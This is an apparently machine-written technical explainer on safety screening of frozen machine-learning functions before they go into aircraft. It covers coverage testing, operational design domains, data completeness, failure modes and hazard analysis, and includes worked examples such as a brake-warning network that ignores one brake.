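# Safety screening of machine-learning functions before they are integrated into aircraft

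## What pre-integration screening checks and why ordinary software tests are not enough

Safety screening checks whether a trained machine-learning function could make an aircraft unsafe in the conditions where it will operate. The aircraft developer does this before installing the function. Engineers create a machine-learning function by fitting a model to data rather than by writing out rules. Some of these functions find the runway in a camera image, and others give advice. For example, Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has built one that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as a compact neural network that replaces a computationally heavy algorithm.

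Aviation already has a demanding process for software, and much of it also applies to machine-learning functions. However, it cannot adequately show that engineers have tested these functions thoroughly or that the functions contain nothing the engineers did not ask for.

### Training a model and freezing it

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. For a runway detector, the examples might be thousands of images on which someone has marked the corners of the runway.

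The model is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the final report of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) in Texas, explains how one works. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, often with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result goes to the next layer of neurons. During training, a loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats these steps many times across the whole set of examples.

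A good score on the training examples is weak evidence that a model works, since its weights were fitted to those examples. Developers therefore hold some data back. They commonly use a validation set to choose between candidate models and a test set to judge the one they chose. (Aviation engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that the requirements are right.) Redman and colleagues propose a slightly different division for aircraft work, which reserves a last portion of the data for testing the executable code on its target hardware.

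Then the developer freezes the model. The network's layout, weights and biases go under configuration control, and nothing may alter them in flight. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls such a model "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. A model that adapts in flight has no fixed version to examine, but a developer can examine a frozen one before it flies, and the findings hold until the model or the conditions around it change. If the developer retrains the model on data from service, the new version needs its own assurance.

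The machine-learning constituent installed on the aircraft consists of the frozen model and the processing that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Software and hardware carry out the calculation. The training data and training tools stay on the ground. This makes the installed product difficult to review on its own, because most of the explanation for the model's behavior lies in those data and tools.

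### Misbehaviour and its neighbours

Misbehaviour means an output, or a series of outputs, that could contribute to an unsafe condition even though no part has broken and the inputs are within the intended operating conditions.

Suppose a runway detector places the runway 30 metres to the left of its true position. A memory chip may have corrupted one of the weights, which is a hardware fault and so not misbehaviour. A programmer may have swapped rows and columns in the code that feeds the image to the network, in which case there is a faulty line to find and correct. The requirement may leave out some runway markings, in which case the detector meets the requirement as written. Or the function that training produced may give the wrong answer for this image, with a low sun on wet concrete, even though the hardware is sound, the code computes that function exactly, and the requirement plainly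 covers this runway.

Screening is mainly meant to find that last case. Coding errors and wrong requirements can also produce unsafe outputs even when nothing is broken, and screening may well find some of them, but engineers have established ways of looking for them.

The standard vocabulary has no comfortable place for the wet-concrete case. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. It counts mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as errors. The detector has not stopped working, and nobody may be able to point to the mistake. The nearest fit is a design error, except that an optimisation algorithm settled the design. Redman and colleagues cite work on car software by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who treat a residual error rate as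 normal for a learned component and conclude that designers must assume it will fail from time to time. (How these failures differ from one another is a subject of its own.)

### The ordinary safety process

The safety process for large aeroplanes begins with effects on the aircraft and works down to circuits and code. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the functions, ask what happens if each one is lost or wrong, and assign a severity to each resulting failure condition. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies this assessment to a learned system that identifies lamps and other devices from their electrical behaviour. It rates mistaking a lamp's colour as having no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a lamp and then powering it as catastrophic, because this might start a fire.

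Severity then determines how often the condition may occur. The FAA circular gives the figures below as average probabilities per flight hour. The last column shows the development assurance level, or required rigour of development, for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
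| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more crew work | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 60,000 hours before retirement, would fly 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about 600 times, and one at 10⁻⁷ about six times. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.06, so the condition would never occur in most such fleets. The rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA treats the numbers as an aid to engineering judgement, so meeting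 them is some evidence in a design's favour but may not be enough.

All this applies to large aeroplanes. For small uncrewed aircraft, level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control, according to the FAA roadmap.

The probability targets suit parts that wear out or break at measurable rates, which software does not. The FAA circular notes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all of a system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers therefore rely on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more of it at the higher levels. EASA will not at first accept learned models at levels A and B. The safety assessment assigns no failure probability to the software. As Redman and colleagues point out, it rests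 on an unstated assumption that the work done at the assigned level is enough to keep a design error from contributing to a hazard.

Engineers verify the finished items last, under the standards DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against the requirements. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests run. Code that no requirement-based test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or an unintended function. Together, tracing and coverage support the claims that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else.

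### Where the process stops working

Both claims depend on having requirements detailed enough to compare with the code. Engineers can write "detect the runway at a distance of three nautical miles", but they cannot define a runway in terms of pixel values, which is why they use a learned model. The detailed description of the intended behaviour is in the labelled examples. Redman and colleagues judged that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the space of possible inputs.

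Requirements tracing fails for a related reason. In ordinary development, an engineer derives lower-level requirements from higher-level ones and can explain each step. The FAA describes these links as broken for learned models, because the lower-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic. An engineer can print out every weight, but no single weight corresponds to "runway" or "three nautical miles", so there is nothing to review it against.

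Aircraft often run the same software on several independent computers. This protects against the failure of any one computer, but it assumes that the software is right. If a frozen model misreads an image, three working computers running that model on the same image will all give the same wrong answer. Redman and colleagues therefore expected that designers might have to change how they use duplicate software.

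### Full coverage from very few tests

The problem with structural coverage is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. For example, a function might need to warn the crew when either main brake is hot. Its inputs, L and R, are the left and right brake temperatures, each scaled from 0 to 1, and "hot" means above 0.5. A programmer would write code that warns if L is above 0.5 or R is above 0.5.

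Now suppose that training has produced this network instead, with two hidden neurons and one output:

- first neuron: h₁ = ReLU(L + R)
- second neuron: h₂ = ReLU(L − R + 1)
- output: h₁ − h₂, with a warning if the result is above zero

| Test | L | R | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Network's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | No warning | No warning |
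| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Warning | Warning |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | No warning | Warning |

Test 1 runs every line of the calculation and passes, so line coverage is 100% after one test. A stricter measure, branch coverage, requires tests to produce both outcomes of every branch in the code. If the programmer has written each ReLU as a branch ("if the sum is above zero, keep it; otherwise use zero"), tests 1 to 3 produce all the outcomes, and the network passes all three tests. In test 4, the left brake is hot but the network gives no warning. This test runs only lines and branches that the earlier tests had already run.

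The warning is missing because the output does not depend on the left brake's temperature. For temperatures between 0 and 1, neither sum falls below zero, so the output is always (L + R) − (L − R + 1) = 2R − 1. Training could easily produce such a rule. On most landings the two brakes heat up about equally, and if all the training examples come from landings like that, a rule that depends only on the right brake fits every one of them. It would also score perfectly on test data from the same landings. Nothing is broken, the code matches the weights and the requirement is clear, so the missing warning is misbehaviour in the sense defined above.

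The programmer's one-line rule would have been tested with a hot left brake and a cool right one, because DO-178C at level A requires tests in which each condition by itself changes the outcome. Applying the same criterion to the network's code adds nothing beyond branch coverage, because each branch there contains only one condition. The structure of hand-written code follows the structure of the task, so tests that cover the code also cover some of the task. A network's code has much the same structure whatever the task, and the differences are in its numerical parameters.

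Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The brake example supports the conclusion that coverage can still reveal dead or unreachable code in the program that runs the network, but gives almost no indication of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have sampled. A paper by Li and co-authors overstated the problem by claiming that criteria such as branch coverage lose all their effectiveness on deep networks. Redman and colleagues reviewed the paper and objected that it offered no evidence for this claim.

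Researchers have tried to fix the measure. Pei and co-authors, whose work the AVSI report also reviews, proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. In the brake network, Test 1 activates both hidden neurons, so it alone would score 100%. A large network would need more tests, but Redman and colleagues found that each study defined its own criterion and compared it too little with the established ones.

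A reviewer can find the fault in the brake network in a minute by reading its six weights and one bias. But a network that classifies handwritten digits, which the same report calls a simple example, may have 630,016 ReLU nodes, too many to check this way.

### What the industry concluded

The AVSI project brought together Airbus, Boeing, Collins and other manufacturers with the FAA and NASA. Its members reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance for learned models. They concluded that any software or hardware that runs a learned model should still meet the intent of the current standards, but that those standards are not sufficient on their own. They also expected the first models used in commercial aviation to be trained during development and fixed before service, and regulators have since taken the same position.

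Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, followed with a joint statement of concerns. SAE published it as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE published it as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. They reviewed existing standards to identify how and why developers could not rely on them for learned systems, as groundwork for a new standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the concerns included whether training data are sufficient, how to minimise unintended behaviour, and how to connect a component described in probabilities to conventional deterministic systems. Like AVSI, the two bodies concluded that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence on its own.

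Neither document called for starting again. The FAA has since said that it expects the existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they require only that a system perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But it finds the software and hardware guidance under those regulations inadequate. Conventional verification can still show that the aircraft's code implements the network as defined, but showing that the network is safe to use requires other evidence.

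### Where screening fits

Screening supplies that evidence between the end of training and installation. Developers define the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the function is meant to work, and check that the data cover it. They work out how the model could fail and how much safe flight depends on its output. They set an acceptable error rate and test the model against it, search for failures using altered inputs and flight simulation, and try to prove that certain failures cannot occur. They repeat the checks on the aircraft computer and add monitors and fallback functions for the errors that remain. Then they decide, with the regulator, whether the function may be installed. The order is not strict, and in particular the ODD has to exist in some form before anyone collects training data.

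## Defining the operating conditions and checking that the data cover them

Engineers can specify the conditions in which the aircraft must be able to find a runway, even though they cannot specify the runway pixel by pixel. They define these conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), which they then use to decide what data to collect. If they leave a condition out, it will probably be missing from both the training and test data, and the model can pass every test without anyone noticing the omission.

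### From the aircraft's mission to the model's inputs

Aviation engineers already divide requirements among the parts of an aircraft, and Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, extend that practice to learned functions. The operational domain covers every foreseeable condition in which the whole product has to work. Engineers give each subsystem its share of that domain, and eventually they give a share to the machine-learning constituent and to the model inside it. Each share is an ODD. (Engineers of self-driving cars use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA calls the operational domain.)

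*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out the steps in more detail. The developer first writes a concept of operations, which describes in plain terms who will use the system, for what purpose, and which tasks stay with the human. It includes scenarios that anyone involved can follow, some of them outside the designed conditions so that the fallback is clear. From these scenarios, the developer defines the operational domain in a table, where each row names one attribute, gives its values, and marks them as included or excluded. Next, the developer breaks the system into functions and marks the ones that a learned model will perform. Only then can the developer write an ODD for each constituent, tracing its parameters back to any counterparts in the operational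 domain.

Some parameters in a machine-learning function's operational design domain (ODD) have no counterpart in the operational domain of the system that contains it. The operational domain of a camera-based landing aid might specify paved runways, daylight and visibility above five kilometres. These conditions include approaches with the sun behind the aeroplane and approaches with the sun just above the runway. A pilot facing the sun can lower a visor, but glare may wipe the runway markings out of the camera image. The ODD of the aid's runway detector therefore needs to include the angle between the sun and the camera's axis. It also needs limits on image blur from vibration and on water, dirt or insects on the lens, which a description of the flight from the pilot's point of view would hardly mention.

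Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur as parameters for optical sensors. Werner and colleagues add the sensor's position, resolution and noise, and suggest that engineers trace the signal's path to the sensor and list everything along it. Many of these quantities are not separate inputs to the model. Rain, for example, is only implicit in the pixels, so the developer has to record it during data collection. Otherwise, nobody can check later whether the images include rain.

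### Ranges, distributions and dependencies

A list of parameters with minimum and maximum values describes a box with one dimension per parameter. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature, and others describe the aircraft, such as speed and pitch. Kaakai and colleagues also include the health of the system, for example whether the function must keep working after a sensor fails.

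The actual ODD is usually smaller than the box because parameters depend on one another. For example, fresh snow does not lie on a runway at 30 °C. The developer also needs to know each parameter's distribution, meaning how often its different values occur. As Werner and colleagues explain, a statement about how well a model generalises is valid only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to support it.

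Kaakai and colleagues give an example with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The operational domain is the aircraft's full flight envelope. A learned function for take-off operates in the slow, low part of it, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes at or above sea level.

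A point in the interior of an ODD is nominal. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has two or more. (The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case, but its example uses two.) A corner is infeasible if its combination of parameter values is not part of the intended operation. Points outside the ODD are outliers.

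| Mach number and altitude | For the constituent | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Nominal | Edge case |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Edge case | Corner case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Corner case | Outlier |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner: no airport has a runway this high | Infeasible corner |
| 0.45 at 5,000 ft | Outlier, although heavy cargo aircraft may take off this fast | Outlier |

At Mach 0.4 and 1,300 feet below sea level, the constituent must still handle the input, but the model must never receive it. The constituent therefore needs a filter in front of the model, and probably a conventional function to handle the inputs that the filter blocks. At Mach 0.45, the operational design domain (ODD) is probably wrong, and the developer can either exclude cargo aircraft or raise the limit to Mach 0.5.

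The model also has to behave correctly at edges and feasible corners, where data are often scarce. A box with two parameters has four corners, and one with ten has 1,024. The share of the box near a limit also grows with the number of parameters. If "near" means within 5% of the range from either end, about 65% of a ten-parameter box is near at least one limit (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Data that cluster around typical values leave most of that box unexamined.

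Some bad data points look nominal. If a processing error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, an outlier at Mach 0.35 ends up in the middle of the take-off ODD, where no range check will catch it. Kaakai and colleagues call such a point an inlier and suggest cross-checking inputs from dissimilar sources.

### An ODD for a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X collision-avoidance systems look up their advice to the pilot, such as to climb or turn, in large tables computed in advance. These tables are hard to fit on current certified avionics, so researchers have tried compressing them with neural networks. The DLR team applied its method to PYCASX, a system of this kind with one constituent for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. Werner's master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), describes the earlier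 version of the work.

The 2026 paper describes the operational domain in 37 rows. The domain includes class C airspace from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, and it excludes adverse weather. Werner and colleagues considered whether each row mattered to the constituent's task. They found that the difference in altitude between the two aircraft mattered, but latitude and absolute altitude did not.

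The range of relative altitude can be calculated from the operational design domain (ODD), which allows 60 seconds before loss of separation. If one aeroplane climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so relative altitude ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. Two aeroplanes meeting head-on at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles in 60 seconds, so the maximum horizontal distance in the ODD is about 122,000 feet.

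An earlier ODD for the same task had only six parameters: the time to loss of separation, the distance, two speeds and two angles. It came from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. The DLR table for the horizontal constituent has 18 rows, although the paper's text gives the total as 16. Its additional parameters include the aircraft type, the pilot's reaction time and how fast the pilot's own aeroplane can turn. The table also has columns for units, distributions and the sensor that supplies each value.

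To show why the turn rate matters, Werner computed one table of advice for an aeroplane that can turn at the required 3 degrees per second, and another for an aeroplane that can turn at only 2 and responds to each instruction at half the expected rate. As an intruder approaches from the side, the second table lists a strong right turn at distances where the first lists a weak one. Both tables satisfy the six-parameter ODD, so a developer following it could train a network on the wrong table, which the longer ODD excludes.

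However, adding rows does not necessarily make an ODD better. Seven of the 18 rows have a single fixed value. Werner and colleagues criticize the earlier ODD for lacking the distributions that EASA requires, but their own ODD has distributions only for the fixed values and leaves the others to be added once the data exist. They also set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research. Taken literally, this excludes every flight with a human pilot from the ODD. The table format also cannot show dependencies, such as a limit on one parameter that applies only under certain flight rules.

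Werner concedes that the extra rows may be redundant here, because the lookup tables come from a simulation whose assumptions are already documented. He still wants the rows in the ODD, since other applications will not have that documentation.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it has examples from every part of the operational design domain (ODD). It is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in service. If one landing in ten takes place at night, a set with equal numbers of day and night images includes both conditions but over-represents night landings. Sound random sampling can also miss a rare condition entirely. If one landing in 1,000 is on a snow-covered runway and engineers pick 1,000 landings at random from service records, the chance of getting no snowy landing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

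To test completeness, engineers compare the data with the ODD's ranges, divide each range into bands, and look for empty ones. Comparing the ranges alone can expose large gaps. Werner searched an existing data set for the vertical system for attributes he had missed, and found none. But that data set stops at 8,000 feet of relative altitude and 40 seconds, while his ODD goes to 10,000 feet and 60 seconds. It spans all the vertical rates in the ODD, so its ranges for the four parameters together span 0.8 × 0.67, or about 53%, of the ODD's volume. The original horizontal data set has only one speed for each aircraft, 200 feet per second for the pilot's own and 185 for the intruder, while the ODD allows speeds up to 600 knots.

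To test whether the data are representative, engineers need outside information about conditions in service, perhaps from flight records and weather archives. They can then compare the proportion of the data in each band with the proportion expected in service, for example using a chi-squared test, which estimates how likely chance alone is to produce differences at least that large. Checking one parameter at a time is not enough, because the data can still lack important combinations. In the earlier brake example, the training data could have had the right spread of temperatures for each brake but no landings with one brake hot and the other cool.

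Training often benefits from extra examples of rare conditions, but an error-rate estimate has to reflect how often each condition occurs in service. A developer may therefore need a different mix of data for each.

Task 1 of MLEAP looked for methods that could measure both properties on aviation data. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's 2024 final report, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, from the technical requirements behind the ODD to other aspects of data quality. The team drew on more than 80 references to select methods, then tested them on small practice data sets, on larger familiar ones, and finally on the project's own applications. These included avoiding collisions, detecting damage in images of aircraft, and transcribing air traffic controllers' speech.

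The results were useful for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. Most of the tools were meant for other purposes, and none measured completeness or representativeness directly. The tools also couldn't separate the influence of even some of the factors, so an expert had to interpret every result. Belkacem and colleagues still found the methods helpful in combination. They recommend using the ODD to set data requirements in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to correct the data set. That feedback should come from the validation set, not the test set.

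### Too many combinations to cover

Checking every combination of operating conditions quickly becomes impossible as parameters are added. Ten parameters, each divided into five bands, give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A million images, each showing a different combination, would leave almost 90% of the combinations uncovered. Dependencies between parameters rule out some combinations, but even if nine in ten were impossible, nearly a million would remain, and one image of each would still be a small sample.

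Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every band of each parameter appears at least once with every band of each other parameter. Ten parameters with five bands each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, making 1,125 in all. Each example covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 examples are necessary, and fewer than 50 are enough if the set is well constructed.

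Pairwise coverage would have exposed the fault in the brake network. With two temperature bands per brake, hot and cool, it requires a test with the left brake hot and the right brake cool, which structural coverage of the network's code did not require.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose that a runway detector fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is dirty. Pairwise coverage guarantees examples with any two of these conditions, but not with all three. Ten parameters with five bands each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of bands, for a total of 15,000. Fifty examples can cover at most 50 × 120 = 6,000 of these, or 40%.

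A covered pair is also weak evidence about a learned model, because the model's output may change within a band. Fifty images would be far too few to train a runway detector anyway. Pairwise coverage makes more sense as a minimum check on a large data set than as a guide to how large the set should be. Engineers can require three-way coverage for parameters they expect to interact.

### Conditions that nobody listed

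This counting applies only to the parameters in the ODD. In the DLR format, leaving an attribute out of the operational domain amounts to assuming that it has no effect on the system. The developer has to justify that assumption, which is hard to do if nobody has noticed the omission.

The flight-envelope example omits air temperature. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a warm day. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off condition at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet that gets a response suited to Mach 0.225, which is wrong even though the inputs are within their limits. The size of the shift is only illustrative, since air 30 °C warmer would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. Training and test data collected only on cool days could fill every cell of the two-parameter ODD without revealing the problem.

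Kaakai and colleagues call such points novelty data. They doubt that a check in flight would detect them, because if developers knew how to recognise the condition, they would have made it a parameter. A check on the output helps only when the wrong answer is also out of range. The argument is convincing for a model with two numerical inputs that don't reflect the temperature. It is weaker for cameras, because smoke changes an image even if nobody listed smoke as a parameter, and a detector of unfamiliar images might respond to it.

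Most of the proposed remedies lengthen the list before training. Werner and colleagues recommend dividing the surroundings into layers and searching each one, drawing a graph of the objects involved and their attributes, and consulting standards and data from similar applications. Subject-matter experts then review the result. For collision avoidance, the graph and the study of the sensors added only the pilot's reaction time and the accuracy of GPS. Werner and colleagues expect both to add more for a camera-based system, but admit that other experts might have drawn a different graph.

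Engineers can also examine what the model has learned. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Methods for explaining a network's outputs can uncover such links between a shape and a type of object, even if nobody thought of traffic cones beforehand, but someone still has to recognise that the link is wrong.

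In-service data can reveal conditions that all of these methods miss, such as cargo aircraft that exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, but these data become available only after the function is in use on aircraft.

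## How learned models fail and how those failures are identified

Engineers can describe the failure of the network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter by its cause, its output and its effect. The cause was that a triangular shape appeared together with a helicopter in the training images. As a result, the network detected an aircraft that was not there. The effect depends on the system that receives this output. A display might show the pilot false traffic, while an automatic avoidance function might turn the aeroplane.

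Engineers fix causes in the data or the training, catch wrong outputs with checks, and limit effects by changing the system around the model. Lists of machine-learning failure modes often mix causes, wrong outputs and effects. For example, a list may present "biased training data" and "missed detection" as alternatives, when the first may produce the second.

### Causes

Missing training data is the most obvious cause of failure. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of a public set of synthetic runway images. The first version contained only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. A detector trained on that first version would have had no examples of two runways side by side.

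Wrong labels can do as much harm as missing images. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners whose positions were usually a few metres off, enough to make a label unusable, and had to correct the coordinates separately for each image source. They also had to decide which runways to label, and chose to mark a runway as a target only if the aeroplane is inside its approach cone, the region from which a landing is acceptable. A detector trained on those targets alone still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways that were just outside the limits. The ordinary score counts these as false detections, although the runways are real and only the labelling rule excludes them.

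A misleading correlation is harder to find because a model that relies on one can still score well on tests. Bougacha and colleagues trained some detectors on images from a single source each and reserved half the airports for testing. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on images from the other four sources. Testing only on new airports in X-Plane would have missed this weakness, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's runway models and textures.

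Small changes to the input, such as a slight blur or shift in an image, greatly alter the output of some models. Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) therefore exempts decision boundaries from its robustness requirement. Engineers still have to find out whether the aircraft will operate near such a boundary.

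Agogino and colleagues list three ways that unfamiliar inputs reach a model: the developer left a parameter out of the ODD, included it but sampled or measured it badly, or failed to filter out inputs that the model was never meant to receive. If the filter is at fault, retraining the model is probably the wrong fix.

Someone may also deliberately tamper with training data to change what the model does, which is called data poisoning. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) warned that aviation guidance at the time gave no protection against data poisoning, and that the groups writing the new standards were considering only unintentional errors. Attackers can also interfere after training by changing what the camera sees. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*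 (2024) names resistance to such attacks as one of three significant challenges for learned runway detectors. In a failure analysis, deliberate corruption differs from an accidental weakness mainly because an attacker can choose when the failure happens instead of waiting for the conditions to arise by chance.

### Wrong outputs

The same few kinds of wrong output recur whatever the cause.

| Wrong output | Example from a runway detector | Why the receiving system may not notice |
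|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The runway is in view but the detector reports nothing | The output is the same when there really is no runway in view |
| False detection | The detector reports a straight road as a runway | The output has the form of a normal detection |
| Wrong value | The detector finds the runway but misplaces its corners | A few pixels look like a small error |
| Misplaced confidence | The corners are wrong and the stated uncertainty is small | The system gives most weight to outputs with small uncertainty |
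| Instability between frames | The corners jump, or the detection comes and goes | Smoothing hides the jumps |

Small errors in the image can cause large errors in the calculated position. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. On test images, their model had a median error of 1.9 pixels, which they consider typically acceptable, and a mean error of 4.4 pixels. The mean is higher because of a long tail of images in which something hides the runway or the frame cuts it off. These images matter most for failure analysis, and the median does not show how large their errors are.

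### From an output to its effects and causes

To list the ways a model can fail, engineers start with its outputs, because there are far fewer kinds of output than kinds of cause. They can use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries in which analysts consider every deviation from the intended behaviour using guide words such as "no", "other than" and "late". In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues report a recent trend towards applying such methods to learned systems, but say these systems raise new technical difficulties.

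One example is a camera that looks for "no entry" signs while an aeroplane taxis. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) present a case study of a camera-based braking system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a similar system that warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. For its sign detector, "no" means a missed sign, "other than" means another object reported as a sign, and "late" means a sign reported when the aeroplane is too close to stop.

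In Pai's system, software after the model confirms a sign only when the model has detected one in enough of the last twelve images, so a miss in a single image need not prevent an alert. If the model misses the sign in too many of the twelve, the crew get no alert and do not know that they should have had one, which is a loss of function. Enough false detections would produce a false alert, which is a malfunction. The safety assessment rates both failures as minor because the pilots are watching for signs themselves.

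How much the twelve images help depends on how different they are. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector must work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. As Pai explains, a frozen model always gives the same response to an identical input. Twelve views of one sign in 1.2 seconds are not identical, but they share the same light, the same dirt on the lens and nearly the same angle, so whatever spoils one image may well spoil the rest. (Whether errors of this sort can have a failure rate is a separate argument.)

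Next, engineers check which causes could produce the deviation. The training set may contain no signs at dusk, or the people labelling it may have skipped signs that were partly hidden. The model's output may also depend on the grass behind the sign. Several of these can be true at once, and the output alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Each cause of failure needs a different check. An engineer can find missing dusk images by counting the images taken at dusk, and missing labels by having a second person label a sample independently. To check whether the model depends on the grass, the engineer needs images of signs without grass and of grass without signs. More test images from the same airports would not reveal this dependence, because they would contain the same grass.

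Agogino and colleagues organise their report around this last step. They cover frozen feedforward networks trained by supervised learning, and set out the minimum kinds of evidence they think certification will need, covering operating conditions, data, requirements, performance and verification. One of their examples is a check that regions labelled "runway" do contain a runway. They suggest dividing the ODD into parts, such as nominal conditions, edges and corners, and analysing the safety effects of the model's responses in each part. They leave open how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality, so a developer can use their report to see that a row in the failure analysis lacks evidence, but not to decide when to stop collecting it. They say that expertise helps in choosing tests, but warn that the results may be biased if the testers are not independent of the developers.

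### A taxiway reported as the runway

At many airports a taxiway runs parallel to the runway, and from the air both look like long, straight, paved strips with painted lines. *Runway vs. Taxiway* (2025) notes that camera-based methods for finding runway lines often rely on simplifying assumptions about line geometry and perform poorly when conditions vary. The table below gives a hypothetical example in which a detector reports the taxiway as the runway and feeds its output to landing guidance.

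| Cause | Output | System effect | Detectability in flight | Screening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few training images with a parallel taxiway | Taxiway outlined, with high confidence | Guidance leads to the taxiway | Low: the outline is steady and has a plausible shape | Score approaches with a parallel taxiway separately, at airports not used in training |
| Some taxiways labelled as runways | As above | As above | Low | Compare labels with surveyed runway coordinates, in the test set too |
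| Output depends on brightness instead of runway markings | Taxiway outlined when the runway is wet and dark | Guidance jumps sideways, or is wrong from the start | High for a jump, low otherwise | Use image pairs that differ only in surface brightness or only in markings |
| Runway and taxiway get nearly equal scores | Outline alternates between the two | Smoothed guidance may aim between them | High, if the check comes before the smoothing | Replay approaches with small changes in position and light |
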